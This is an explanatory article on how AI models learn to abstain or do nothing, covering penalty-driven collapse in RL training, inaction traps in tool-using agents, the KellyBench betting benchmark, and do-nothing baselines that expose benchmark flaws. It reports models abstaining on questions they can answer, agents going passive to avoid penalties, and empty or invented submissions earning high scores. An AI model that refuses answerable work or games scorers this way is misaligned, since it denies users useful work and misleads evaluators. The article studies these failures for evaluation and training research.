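If the model answers a question correctly with probability $q$, its average reward for answering is $m = (1+\lambda)q - \lambda$, and its expected reward is $\sigma(v)\,m$. Training moves $v$ in the direction that raises the expected reward, at a speed proportional to the slope, $\sigma'(v)\,m$. The factor $\sigma'(v) = \sigma(v)(1-\sigma(v))$ is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, 0.0066 at $v$ = −5 and 0.000045 at $v$ = −10. A model that rarely answers has little to learn from because it rarely receives a reward or penalty for an answer.

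Developers usually add a second force, which is supposed to prevent the model from changing too much. They subtract a penalty proportional to $D(\text{new}\,\|\,\text{original})$, the measure of distance between two sets of probabilities that also appeared in the discussion of betting. This is the KL penalty, and it acts like an anchor. If the gate started at $v_0$ and the anchor has strength β, the total push on $v$ is

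$$\sigma'(v)\,\big[\,m - \beta(v-v_0)\,\big].$$

The second term in the brackets pulls $v$ back towards $v_0$, more strongly the further $v$ is from it. But $\sigma'(v)$ multiplies both terms, so the pull and the reward signal both fade as the gate closes.

If λ = 4.5, the break-even probability is 0.818, and answering a question that the model gets right a quarter of the time is worth −3.125 on average. Suppose the gate starts at $v_0$ = 5 and β is 0.01, a typical value. When $v$ has fallen to −5, the reward pushes it down with a force of 0.021 and the anchor pulls it up with a force of 0.0007. The two forces would balance only at around $v$ = −308, where the chance of an answer is effectively zero.

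The anchor also penalizes complete silence only slightly. If the original model answered 99.3% of the time, the distance to a model that never answers is about 5, so the penalty for complete silence is 0.05 points at β = 0.01. Che and colleagues note that measuring the distance in the opposite direction, as $D(\text{original}\,\|\,\text{new})$, would prevent total silence, because that distance grows without limit as the chance of answering approaches zero. A bonus for randomness, another common safeguard, fades in the same way as the usual anchor.

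### Three conditions for collapse

It is right for the gate to close on a question that the model gets right only a quarter of the time. The collapse that concerns Che and colleagues also closes it on questions that the model can answer, and in the class of models they analyse this takes three conditions together:

- Answering every question loses points on average.
- The questions share a gate whose signal has a limited range, so that training on one question changes the others.
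- Abstaining is an action that the model can choose during training.

Suppose 80% of the training questions are hard, with a 25% chance of success, and 20% are easy, with a 95% chance. At λ = 4.5, an answer to a hard question is worth −3.125 on average and an answer to an easy one is worth 0.725. Answering everything therefore averages −2.36 per question, while answering only the easy questions averages 0.145 over the same set.

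If each question had its own gate, the gates on the easy questions would stay open, because answering them earns a positive reward on average. Che and colleagues prove that separate gates end up following Chow's rule, except very close to the break-even probability. But a language model doesn't have a separate gate for each question. In their simplified version, the language model computes one confidence signal between 0 and 1, multiplies it by a weight, and adds an offset that is the same for all questions. Lowering the offset quickly stops the losses on the hard questions, but it also stops the model from answering the easy ones.

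The model could still recover by giving more weight to its confidence signal, so that easy questions stand out again. It learns this slowly because $\sigma'(v)$ is now small for every question. The weight grows roughly with the logarithm of training time, so if recovery requires a few more units of weight, it takes several times as long. Che and colleagues therefore describe the silence as a long plateau from which a model can eventually escape.

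The reward curve looks healthy throughout. In the example, the average reward rises from −2.36 to 0 as the model goes silent. The best possible policy earns 0.145, so silence achieves 94% of the possible improvement. Che and colleagues prove that, under conditions that can be checked during training, the remaining loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/$t$, where $t$ is training time. A developer who watches only the reward sees a curve that rises quickly and then levels off, as in a successful run. The developer can see the failure only by also tracking coverage.

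### How group normalization erases the penalty

The calculation above assumes that training uses the rewards as the designer set them. GRPO divides them by the group's standard deviation, which cancels λ when answers are rare.

Take a group of eight responses in which seven abstain and one is wrong. The rewards are seven zeros and −λ, so the average is −λ/8 and the standard deviation is $\lambda\sqrt{7}/8$. The advantage of the wrong answer is

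$$\frac{-\lambda + \lambda/8}{\lambda\sqrt{7}/8} = -\sqrt{7} \approx -2.65.$$

The single answer's advantage would be −2.65 at any penalty weight if it were wrong, and +2.65 if it were right. Right and wrong answers therefore count equally, as they do when λ is 1, and training favours answering whenever the chance of success is above 0.5.

Normalization shifts the break-even probability only when the model answers much less often than once per group. When answers are more common, it changes the speed of learning but leaves the break-even probability where the designer set it. At λ = 4.5, training therefore discourages answers to questions with a chance of success between 0.5 and 0.818 while those answers are common, and encourages them once they are rare. If each question has its own gate, the answer rate for these questions settles at around one per group, so the group size, not the penalty,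 determines how often the model answers them.

Che and colleagues checked this on a small gate trained with signals from a real language model. Where answers were rare, the push on the gate was the same at λ = 1, 4 and 9. When they increased the group size from 64 to 256, the answer rate at which the behaviour changed fell by a factor of 3.79, close to the predicted 4.

Normalization does not restore answers to questions the model has completely stopped answering. If all eight responses in a group abstain, every reward is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. When the model answers with probability 0.001, this happens in 99.2% of groups. One popular remedy is to discard such groups and sample new ones until some of the rewards differ. Che and colleagues prove that this leaves the expected effect of the reward per sampled response unchanged, so reaching the same result takes as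 many responses as it would without the remedy.

This analysis also explains why TruthRL and TIAR can succeed. Both set λ to 1, so replacing the penalty weight with 1 makes no difference. Their training questions may also have been easy enough that answering all of them did not lose points on average. Che and colleagues caution that a rising reward in such runs is not evidence against collapse. The accuracy figures of Pan and colleagues are evidence against it, because a model that always abstained could not have answered 87% of the answerable questions correctly.

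### A model that stops answering questions it can answer

Che and colleagues tested the theory by training all 1.5 billion parameters of Qwen2.5-1.5B on short factual questions. They used a version of group training that does not divide by the standard deviation, so λ did not cancel out. As in the example, 80% of the questions were hard for the model and 20% were easy, and the break-even probability was 0.818.

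The model had to begin each response with one of two symbols, one for answering and one for refusing, so the researchers could read the exact probability of an answer instead of estimating it from samples. They tracked this probability on 500 easy questions held out of training.

The median started at 1.000, fell to between 0.004 and 0.008 within ten training steps in the three runs, and was below 0.00002 by step 8,000. When Che and colleagues forced the model to answer each question 256 times, it was still right 94 to 97% of the time on average. In each run, its accuracy on at least 432 of the 500 questions stayed above the break-even probability at every check, even allowing for sampling error.

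This forced-action test is strong evidence that the model was wrong to abstain. Under the same reward that had trained it not to answer, an answer with a 95% chance of success had an expected value of about 0.73 points.

Che and colleagues repeated each run as a control, with the same random numbers and the same anchor but no reward signal from the hard questions. The median probability of answering the easy questions then stayed at 1.000 throughout all three runs. The losses on the hard questions had therefore made the model stop answering the easy ones in the original runs.

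At the end of training, the silent model's reward gradient was exactly 0, compared with 108 in the control at the same step. The anchor's gradient on the silent model's gate was below 0.0000000002. These results match the theory, which predicts that both gradients vanish together.

A larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, recovered in its only run. Even before training, when it had the option to abstain, it answered only 51% of the questions it could answer. Its gate also collapsed by step 10 and stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. Between steps 6,310 and 7,943, the gate's median rose back to 1.0, but its mean reached only 0.65, so the model was still declining many of the easy questions.

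The larger model's late recovery shows that it could learn to answer many of these questions, which supports the diagnosis of a learning trap. A developer who stopped training at step 6,000 would have concluded that the penalty had ruined the model, and would have missed the partial success visible by step 8,000. A single run is not enough to tell how often such recoveries happen or how long they usually take.

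The evidence covers only one family of models and short factual questions, and Che and colleagues built the training mixture so that answering every question would lose points. Such losses may be common in practice, since most leading models scored below zero on a public test with λ = 1 when it launched in 2025. The gate is a bigger source of uncertainty, because most chatbots can refuse at any point and in any words, and Che and colleagues did not test such refusals. Their proofs also assume a simpler structure than a real language model has, so only the experiments show that the collapse occurs in a real model.

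### Reporting confidence instead of abstaining

As a remedy, Che and colleagues propose training the model without the option to abstain, so that it cannot learn to abstain on every question. The model answers each question and also reports a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1. After training, the system compares $c$ with the break-even probability and withholds the answer if $c$ is lower.

The reward must be highest, on average, when the model's reported confidence matches its chance of being right. The model receives $1-(Y-c)^2$, a form of the Brier score, where $c$ is its reported confidence and $Y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If it has a 70% chance of being right, reporting 0.7 gives an average reward of 0.79, compared with 0.75 for reporting 0.9 and 0.30 for reporting 0.

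Used alone, this score would reward deliberately wrong answers. A model with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.79 points on average if it tries to answer correctly and reports 0.3, but it would earn a full point by giving a deliberately wrong answer and reporting 0. Che and colleagues add a separate reward for being right, which must be worth more than 1 point to remove this incentive at every level of confidence. They used 2 points, so a model that tries to answer correctly earns an average of 0.79 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.39, compared with 1 for a model that answers wrongly on purpose.

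They first compared the two methods in a simulation at λ = 4.5, with models that differed in how well they could tell easy questions from hard ones.

| Ability to tell questions apart | Best possible coverage | Coverage with abstention as an action | Coverage with a confidence report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 3.5% | 0% | 3.4% |
| Medium | 25.9% | 0% | 24.6% |
| Strong | 46.9% | 0% | 44.2% |

The results with real language models are similar but less complete. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's confidence reports would have let it answer only 47% of a group of questions that it could get right more than 90% of the time. After training, this share, called coverage, was between 78% and 81% in three runs, and accuracy had risen from 43% to 69%. A single run of the larger model ended with 98% coverage and 94% accuracy.

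In these experiments, a small added component read the model's confidence from its internal state. The method has not been tested with models that have to state their confidence in words, as they would in many applications. Che and colleagues cite evidence that such statements depend more on how firmly the model has committed to an answer than on whether the answer is right.

A confidence report also makes it easier to correct a badly chosen penalty. When abstention is a trained action, each value of λ needs a separate model, so *Honesty over Accuracy* trained six. A designer who uses confidence reports can train one model and choose the threshold afterwards, for instance 0.5 for a quiz and 0.99 for medical advice.

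The method requires letting the model answer every question during training. This is fine for trivia, where a wrong answer harms nobody. It is harder for a system that learns by making phone calls or changing files, because each attempt has real effects.

### Penalties for agents that use tools

In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) study penalties for such agents. Their motivating example is an agent that phones companies on a customer's behalf. It must follow rules that do not count toward task success, such as not calling outside business hours. A reward for success cannot teach these rules, and breaking them often makes success more likely.

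One method adds automatic checks to the reward for success. The agent receives a specific penalty for each forbidden action it takes, such as running a destructive command, and a small credit for each required step, such as reading a file before overwriting it.

These extra signals are most useful when the agent always fails. If all eight attempts at a task fail, they all earn the same reward for the outcome, and the agent learns nothing from them in group training. But if two of the eight ran a destructive command, the penalty lowers their reward below that of the others, so training can at least discourage the command. However, an attempt in which the agent did nothing also avoids the penalty. When the penalty is the only thing that distinguishes the attempts, training can push the agent towards inactivity. Li and Shi call this the inaction trap.

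Li and Shi trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion parameters, to prove mathematical theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. One version received a penalty for each step that Lean rejected and no reward for completing a proof. Its success rate fell to essentially zero in all three runs. An agent that never attempts a proof gets the highest possible score under this scheme, so the failure is a mis-set reward and not a learning trap, despite Li and Shi's name for it.

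With a credit for progress added, two of three runs still collapsed, while the third reached perfect success. An active policy probably did score better than doing nothing here, so the two failures look more like learning traps. Three versions that had no penalty and gave some credit for valid steps or progress kept working in every run.

In a second experiment, Li and Shi combined penalties with a reward for success. They trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, on TerminalBench, where an agent carries out tasks by typing commands into a real computer system. The figures are averages over five runs.

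| | Reward for success only | Reward for success plus penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 12.2% | 9.7% |
| Violations per episode | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Productive actions per episode | about 4 | about 13 |

The last row is the most relevant to inaction, because an agent that did nothing would also have had few violations. This agent became more active, and its violations fell from nearly one per productive action to about one per twenty.

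Task success was near its minimum with both rewards, and the difference between them was well within the variation between runs. The experiment shows that penalties can reduce harmful actions without making an agent passive, but it cannot show how much they would lower task success for an agent that usually succeeds. In simpler system-administration and customer-service tasks, Li and Shi report high success and almost no violations with models of up to 8 billion parameters.

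In a related experiment on fixing software bugs, productive actions rose from about 1.5 per episode to 6.5 in one run and 11.4 in the other, but the agent still fixed essentially no bugs. Li and Shi acknowledge that part of this increase was bound to happen because the training gave credits for some of the same actions.

### Four rules for penalties

Li and Shi's first rule is to penalize specific bad actions and never a lack of progress. An agent that loses points for each unproductive step can avoid the loss by taking no steps. A penalty for idle time, like the robot's 0.1 points per step, would not prevent this, because a language-model agent can usually end the episode at any time.

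The second rule is to keep the reward for success as the main reason to act, as the theorem-proving experiment shows. The third is to pair each penalty with a credit for the correct alternative. An agent penalized for overwriting files it has not read could avoid the penalty by reading them first or by never writing to files, and only a credit for reading favours reading first. In Li and Shi's tests, removing the credits made learning slower and less stable.

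The last rule is that the correct behaviour must be hard to fake and that the agent must sometimes try it during training, because a credit has no effect on an action the agent never tries. In one task, the agent had to read an access file and request permission before it could change a protected file. If it skipped either step, the system reported success but changed nothing. No method that relied on rewards alone solved this task, even when the prompt stated the rule. After Li and Shi added a single demonstration to the training, the agent succeeded on every test case.

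One experiment tested whether a model could judge violations itself by replacing the automatic checks with the agent's own assessment of its behaviour in a customer-service task. The agent caught every violation but raised false alarms about 6% of the time. Training with these judgements produced no successes in three runs, while training with the automatic checks had an average success rate of 33%. The spread around that average matches one run with complete success and two with none, so the automatic checks' advantage in task success may come from a single run.

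Even exact rules can lead to inaction if they have little to do with the task. In an airline customer-service test, Li and Shi trained an agent with general rules about confirming before making risky changes to a booking. Within a few rounds of training, it stopped making such changes. The agent kept making them when Li and Shi instead used rules from the airline's policy, such as looking up a reservation before modifying it, paired those rules with credits, and phased them out early. It still did no better on average than an agent trained only on success, because the rules specified which changes were allowed but not which one the customer wanted.

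## Simulated betting markets, where not betting beats most models

A bettor that stakes nothing keeps its money, so in a betting market the value of doing nothing is known exactly. In April 2026, Grady and colleagues at the AI company General Reasoning published KellyBench, which uses this setting to test how existing language models behave when acting usually loses money. They did not train the models on the task.

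### How the season works

Each run simulates the 2023–24 season of the English Premier League, which has 120 matchdays. The agent starts with £220, rescaled to £100,000 in the published results. On each matchday it sees the fixtures and real bookmakers' odds from shortly before kickoff. It can bet on a home win, a draw, an away win, or more or fewer than 2.5 goals. After the matches it receives the results and player statistics, which it can use to improve its forecasts. The agent writes its own forecasting programs and has no internet access.

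The reward for a matchday is the change in the logarithm of the agent's wealth $W$:

$$r_t = \log\frac{W_{t+1}}{W_t}.$$

The Kelly stake maximizes the average of this reward. An agent that stakes nothing gets a reward of exactly 0 each day and finishes the season with the money it started with.

A bettor who knows no more than the bookmaker loses about 5p for every pound staked, because the bookmaker's margin is about 5.3%. If it staked 5% of its wealth on each of 115 successive bets, it would lose a quarter of its wealth on average.

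Grady and colleagues foresaw that an agent might avoid such losses by not taking part. They therefore required at least one bet per matchday, to make agents put effort into forecasting, and the tool that advances the season will not run without one. But a penny bet is enough, so an agent could obey the rule and still do almost nothing. A penny on each of the 120 matchdays comes to £1.20, or about 0.5% of the starting money, and the expected loss on those bets is about 6p.

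### Losses for every model

Grady and colleagues ran each of five models five times. They call these runs seeds, because each starts from a different random number.

| Model | Average return | Best seed | Worst seed | Average number of bets | Log loss above the market's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 115 | 0.016 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 202 | 0.016 |
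| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 221 | 0.054 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 360 | 0.068 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 178 | 0.080 |

An agent that staked nothing would have returned 0%, which is better than every model's average. Only 3 of the 25 seeds made a profit. The most profitable seed's result depended on one bet of £8.64, at odds of 10, on a match between Arsenal and Aston Villa. The bet paid £86.40. If it had lost and the later bets had stayed the same, the seed would have ended about 5% down.

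Some agents worked out when not to bet but bet anyway. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function for Kelly stakes, which returned zero whenever a bet had no expected profit. It never used the function when betting because it kept sending badly formatted commands, and with one of them it accidentally staked 98% of its remaining money on a single match. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro loosened its threshold until it accepted bets with an expected loss of up to 10%, and went bankrupt.

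### Two ways to keep the money

One GPT-5.4 seed did choose to stay out. Before its first bet, it used roughly 160 tool calls to build and test forecasting models, then compared its forecasts with the market's. Its log loss (the average of −log of the probability assigned to the actual outcome, where lower is better) was 0.974, and the market's was 0.971. It concluded that it had no edge and bet a penny on 60% of the matchdays.

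In an earlier version of the paper, Grady and colleagues also tested Arcee Trinity, which placed no bets in two of its three seeds because it failed to find the betting tools or use them correctly. The South Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun reported in *첨단 AI 모델들이 프리미어리그 경기에 베팅했더니···“모두 손실* that models in that version had to bet on every matchday, so these two seeds presumably never got past the first.

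The GPT-5.4 seed abstained based on evidence, whereas Trinity never made a decision about betting. Yet a ranking by money left at the end would have put the two idle Trinity seeds above every model in the table. Grady and colleagues avoided this scoring artefact by leaving Trinity out of the main results. It is easy to tell the two cases apart from the record of tool calls, but not from the bank balance.

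A few agents also stopped betting because they lost track of the season. One Kimi K2.5 run declared the task complete six times and went about eighteen matchdays without betting, then resumed with stakes of a tenth of a penny.

### Was staying out the best decision?

The log loss figures are the best evidence that it was. On the bets they placed, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had log losses 0.016 worse than the market's. By the Kelly growth formula, a bettor who fully trusted these forecasts would lose about 1.6% of their wealth per bet, even without the bookmaker's margin. The figures cover only matches the models chose to bet on, where they were likely to disagree with the market, so they are suitable for judging those bets but are a poor measure of the models' forecasts in general.

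For example, in the first match of the season, a Claude Opus 4.6 agent gave Burnley, a newly promoted team, a 40.1% chance of beating Manchester City, the reigning champions. The odds implied 12.5%. The agent staked only a quarter of the Kelly amount, but because it had overestimated Burnley's chances so badly, that was still £17 of its £220. It lost that bet and two smaller ones.

Grady and colleagues argue that the models could have done much better with the data they had. Experts who had worked at betting funds helped write a 52-point rubric for judging strategies, with criteria such as whether a strategy treats promoted teams separately. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 26.5%. The models mostly ignored the detailed player data, and in 22 of the 25 seeds they had no general way to handle promoted teams. Seeds in which the model kept adapting during the season averaged −11.1%, compared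 with −70.0% for those in which it never did, although the stronger models also adapted more.

In a further test, three Claude Opus 4.6 seeds received the rubric in advance. Their average return rose from −11.2% to −0.7%, which was still slightly worse than staking nothing. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from better forecasts. The rubric awards points for cautious staking, and an agent's return will move towards 0% if it bets less, even if its forecasts stay the same.

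Better evidence that someone could profit comes from a person with two years of experience in football modelling. Given a week to build a model, this bettor tried about 260 possible predictors, kept fewer than 10, and gained 5.1% over 39 bets. But by the model's own probabilities, those bets had a 38% chance of losing money overall, so one profitable season is weak evidence of an edge. A deep-learning researcher without betting experience, given the same week, lost 4.3%.

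Given their forecasts, the models were therefore probably right to stake nothing, or a penny where the rules required a bet. A more careful forecaster might have done better with the same data. The benchmark is also right to give inaction a reward of zero, since a bettor who stays out neither gains nor loses. The designers included the one-bet rule because they also wanted to see the models try.

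KellyBench includes three earlier seasons for training, but a model trained on them might learn to stop betting before it learned to forecast well. If its early forecasts lost money, cutting its stakes would be the quickest way to raise its reward. Once it was betting only pennies, good and bad forecasts would earn almost the same reward, so training would do little to improve them. Not betting would be correct at first, but it could then keep the model from learning to bet profitably.

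### One season is a small sample

All 25 seeds use the same season's matches, so running more of them does not show how the models would do in another year. The season was also unusual, with fewer draws than normal and 3.28 goals per match, compared with a historical average of 2.67.

The ranking is uncertain too. Kyunghyang Shinmun reported averages from the earlier version, which used three seeds per model, of −11% for Claude Opus 4.6, −13.6% for GPT-5.4 and −43.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With five seeds, Gemini fell to −66.0% and GPT-5.4 moved ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, but the difference between those two is not statistically significant.

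The models may also have remembered some results, because the season ended before their training did. GPT-5.4 recalled the score of Burnley's opening match, but noted that it should rely on its forecasting model and did so. Such memories would have made betting more profitable, so they can't explain the losses.

### Later models at the World Cup

*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) avoided the memory problem by testing models on matches that had not happened yet. About a day before each of the 104 matches, four AI assistants searched the web, gave probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, and staked between $0 and $100 of virtual money. The assistants could abstain, and together they placed 335 of a possible 416 bets. Three of the four were not in KellyBench's main results.

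| Assistant | Bets | Profit or loss | Return on money staked | Share of bets against the market's favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73 | −$275 | −18.1% | 58% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 55 | +$118 | +8.0% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 103 | +$322 | +3.7% | 14% |
| Grok | 104 | +$650 | +10.3% | 5% |

Here three of the four assistants beat an agent that staked nothing. (The returns are not comparable with KellyBench's, which measure the change in the agent's whole bankroll.) The assistants do not seem to have had better information than the market, though. None had a better Brier score than the market, and the four chose the same most likely result in 92% of matches.

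Favourites won more often in this tournament than the odds implied. Teams given a 62% chance of winning won 78% of the time. A bettor who put $100 on the favourite in every match would have made $1,041, more than any of the assistants. Grok did best of the assistants by following nearly the same rule. In a tournament with more upsets, it could easily have lost money on its 104 bets.

Claude abstained on 31 matches and still had the worst result, because it bet on the wrong ones. It mentioned the market's odds in every forecast but bet against the favourite more than half the time, and those bets lost 24% of the money staked. It also tended to stake more when it was less confident. Abstaining helps only if a bettor skips the bets that are likely to lose. Claude instead chose matches where it disagreed with the market, a problem similar to the one Benter's corrections were designed to prevent.

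### Losing by trading too much

*PredictionMarketBench* (2026) tests agents on prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if some event happens. It includes an agent that trades at random, which makes it possible to distinguish choosing bad trades from trading too often.

An agent based on GPT-4.1 nano, a small and fairly old model, lost 2.77% over four episodes, while the random agent lost 0.13%. The language model lost more because it traded 25 times as many contracts (2,077, compared with 83). It lost about 5 cents per contract and the random agent lost about 6 cents, so its choices were hardly different from chance.

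A third agent followed a fixed rule that trades when a price strays far from its recent average. It gained 1.67%, nearly all of it in one episode about the price of Bitcoin. In a college football episode, the rule triggered no trades and the agent scored zero, while the language model lost 3.41%. Four episodes are too few to establish that the rule is profitable, but the football episode is a clear case where an agent that could decline to trade did better than one that kept trading.

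### What counts as doing nothing with stocks

In a stock market, doing nothing can mean holding cash, or buying a broad set of shares once and leaving them alone. Stocks tend to rise over long periods, so holding cash is a much weaker baseline than not betting is in a betting market.

In *StockBench* (2025), the buy-and-hold baseline gained only 0.4% over four months, and most of the language models beat it. Several gained more than 2%, which also beat cash. *When Agents Trade* (2025) also found that agents trading live often did better than buying and holding, but its results varied a lot with the choice of model. One agent gained 3.79% on a stock running on GPT-4.1 and lost 6.89% on the same stock running on Claude Sonnet 4.

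These results are evidence against any general claim that language models should stay out of markets, but only weak evidence of skill. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, ran six models 91 times over three periods in the US market. Two runs of the same model that differed only in random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. Wang's periods were longer than four months, but a lead of about two points in a single short test could still be luck.

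Wang's three periods also show how much the value of holding cash depends on the year. A fund that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, gained 17.2% in 2020, lost 18.6% in 2022 and gained 12.1% from January to mid-November 2026. An agent that never bought a share would have trailed the fund in 2020 and 2026 but beaten it in 2022. In this benchmark it would also have earned a little interest, because idle cash receives the return on short-term government debt.

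To separate skill from market movements, Wang calculated each run's alpha, the part of its return not explained by the overall market or by investment styles such as favouring fast-growing companies. No run had a statistically significant alpha. When Wang replaced each chosen stock with a random one from the same sector on the same day, the agents' choices ranked at the 54th percentile on average, compared with the 50th expected by chance. The agents would probably have lost little by holding a similar mix of funds instead of picking stocks.

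The amount of cash an agent holds may be a poor measure of its judgement. Wang added one rule to the prompt of an agent based on GPT-5.6 Luna, asking it to hold 30% cash when markets looked uncertain or risky. The share of its money in stocks fell by 30.3 percentage points, and its drawdown, the largest fall from a peak, shrank by 9.4 points. Holding cash may also partly explain why every model in *StockBench* had a smaller drawdown than the baseline's 15.2%. The best models had drawdowns between 11% and 14%, which an investor could match by keeping between 8% and 28% of their money in cash and the rest in the baseline portfolio.

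### Transaction costs and trained traders

These language models were trained before they entered the market. A trading agent trained from scratch could learn to stay in cash to avoid transaction costs. *Deep reinforcement learning for time series* (2018) describes a simple version of this set-up, in which holding cash earns 0, holding a share earns the change in its price, and buying a share earns that change minus a fixed cost of 3.3.

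Suppose the price rises by 0.5 per step. An agent that buys and holds for 20 steps gains 10 and pays 3.3, for a profit of 6.7. An agent that is still exploring at random, and sells with a chance of one half at each step, holds a share for only two steps on average. It gains 1 and pays 3.3, for a loss of 2.3. If these losses teach the agent to stop buying before it has learned to hold, it can't learn to hold, which would be a learning trap. If the price rose for only six steps, even a perfectly timed purchase would lose 0.3, and staying in cash would be correct. Clear published cases of trained trading agents that ended up in cash for either reason are hard to find.

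One way to discourage a trading agent from holding cash is to stop giving cash a reward of zero. In *High-Dimensional Stock Portfolio Trading with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the reward for holding cash is the average return of all the available stocks over the next period, because the agent could have invested the money in one of them. If that average is 1%, buying a stock that gains 0.6% scores worse than holding cash, and so does buying one that gains 1.2% at a transaction cost of 0.3%. In a falling market, the reward for holding cash is negative, although real cash loses nothing. If the average stock falls by 2%, buying one that falls by 1% scores better than holding cash, as long as the transaction cost is below 1%.

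## Benchmarks tested with an agent that does nothing

In a betting test, an agent that stakes nothing keeps the money it started with. In most other tests of AI systems, nobody knows what doing nothing scores until someone tries it. The simplest way to find out is to submit an agent that returns immediately without reading the task. This costs almost nothing, because the agent never calls a language model. Its score is a baseline, and other agents that score close to it have given little evidence of ability.

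In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, a checklist for people who build tests of AI agents, Yuxuan Zhu and colleagues recommend reporting the score of an agent that does nothing. Few builders had done so. Four of the ten benchmarks they reviewed, WebArena, OSWorld, KernelBench and MLE-bench, came with no result for a trivial agent. Their sample report for BIRD, where agents write database queries, includes a do-nothing score of 0%, which is the correct score for a sound test of that kind.

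### The idle airline agent

In τ-bench, agents serve simulated customers of an airline (50 tasks) and a retailer (115 tasks) and must follow a written policy. Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that does nothing, and it passed 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% for a GPT-4o agent, but only 6.0% of the retail tasks.

The do-nothing agent passed the tasks in which the correct outcome, such as denying a refund, leaves the database unchanged. In some other tasks, the scorer also checks the agent's replies for required text.

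The idle agent's lead over GPT-4o does partly reflect real mistakes by GPT-4o, though. An agent that left the database alone in all 19 of these tasks would have scored at least 38%, so the GPT-4o agent must have failed some of them, presumably by changing bookings it should have left alone. A real airline would rather have a silent agent than one that gives forbidden refunds, but the customer still needs an answer, and the test was meant to measure whether the agent can apply the rules.

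τ-bench also has a stricter measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of $k$ separate attempts. This makes the problem worse. An agent with an independent 60% chance of success on every attempt has a pass^k of only 13% at $k$ = 4. The idle agent does the same thing every time, so it stays at 38% however large $k$ is.

Zhu and colleagues also tried an agent that prints the whole database. It passed the few additional tasks whose required text is copied from the records, for a total of 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks.

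In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Yonghong Zhang and colleagues tested an empty transcript on the 115 retail tasks, and it passed 5 of them (4.3%). The earlier audit implies about two more passes, but both audits put the retail floor at around 5%. The problem is serious in the airline part and minor in the retail part because far more of the airline tasks involve a request that the agent should turn down.

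One fix is to report scores for the two kinds of task separately. Suppose one agent passes all 19 of the tasks that need no change and 6 of the other 31, while another passes 5 of the 19 and 20 of the 31. Both score 50%, but the first agent usually fails when a customer needs something changed.

### What the later versions changed

The successor, *τ²-Bench* (2025), adds a telecoms domain and splits the scoring criteria into categories that check the database, what the agent told the customer, and whether the agent took a required action. The last of these could prevent an agent that does nothing from passing, since a task could require the agent to look up the ticket before refusing.

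Whether an idle agent passes a τ²-bench task depends on which checks the task uses. *MAD-OPD* (2026), which uses the benchmark to test a training method, describes the official scorer as an exact match on the final database, which an idle agent can pass. According to *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), the reference solutions in the telecoms domain list only actions that change something. A check built from those lists gives the same result for an agent that looked up the account and refused as for one that did nothing.

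Other revisions dealt with wrong answer keys. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps 26 of the 50 airline tasks. It leaves out tasks with ambiguous instructions or impossible dates, and tasks where the answer key contradicts the policy, for example by requiring the agent to cancel a flight that the policy forbids cancelling. Where the key contradicted the policy in this way, the original test marked correct abstention as a failure.

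Correcting such a key could raise the do-nothing score. If the key says "cancel" but the policy forbids it, the corrected key is an unchanged database, which the idle agent gets right unless the correction also adds a requirement, such as telling the customer why the airline refused.

The current version is τ³-bench. systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench* dates it to March 2026 and lists corrected task sets, voice conversations and a banking domain among its additions. The maintainers now mark the original code as outdated. Harbor's *sierra-research/tau3-bench* (2026) counts 375 tasks in four domains. The 38% should not be applied to τ³-bench without running the idle agent again, but none of these changes by itself would reduce the agent's score to zero.

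An agent can also gain from not finishing a task if the benchmark leaves that task out of the score. *MAD-OPD* follows what it describes as τ²-bench's default rule, which excludes episodes that fail to execute, including crashes caused by the agent's own badly formatted commands. It accepts a run if at least 90% of the episodes execute normally. Under this rule, an agent that passes 60 of 100 tasks and crashes on 10 scores 60 out of 90, or 67%. If the crashes come mostly on hard tasks, the agent benefits from not completing them.

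### Empty work in the right format

WebArena, which tests agents on copies of websites, includes questions whose correct answer is "N/A". Zhu and colleagues found that the language model grading these answers accepted an empty reply as correct. An agent that returns nothing will miss other scoring flaws, however, because some tests award points for the form of a submission.

ComtradeBench, which Zhang and colleagues built and then audited, is a stronger example. The agent has to download pages of trade records from an unreliable service, remove duplicates and submit the result. The original scorer checked details such as whether the row count matched the one the agent had declared and whether the agent had logged its retries, but it never compared the records with the true ones.

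Zhang and colleagues submitted an empty data file with well-organized documentation, and it scored 0.648 out of 1. A file of invented records scored 0.987, the same as the correct file. Under a new scorer that compares submissions with the true records, the empty and invented files both score zero.

Real models do submit empty files. In 16 of 30 runs of one task, GPT-4o kept asking for page 0 of a list that starts at page 1. It then submitted a correctly formatted file with no rows and reported in a log that it could not fetch the data. This submission received two-thirds of the marks, which is too many, although an honest report of failure is of some use to a user.

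In another comparison of models on the same task, Llama-3.3-70B averaged 0.523 under the original scorer even though its submissions contained no correct records. GPT-4o-mini failed to submit anything and scored zero. Testing the benchmark only with an agent that does nothing would therefore not have revealed the flaw, so auditors should also try the emptiest submission the format allows.

Some scorers pass this kind of test. Zhang and colleagues examined part of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, which checks whether a model writes the right command for a request. Its scorer rejected commands with empty arguments in all 400 cases they tried and accepted correct commands in all 400.

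### When zero is a fair mark

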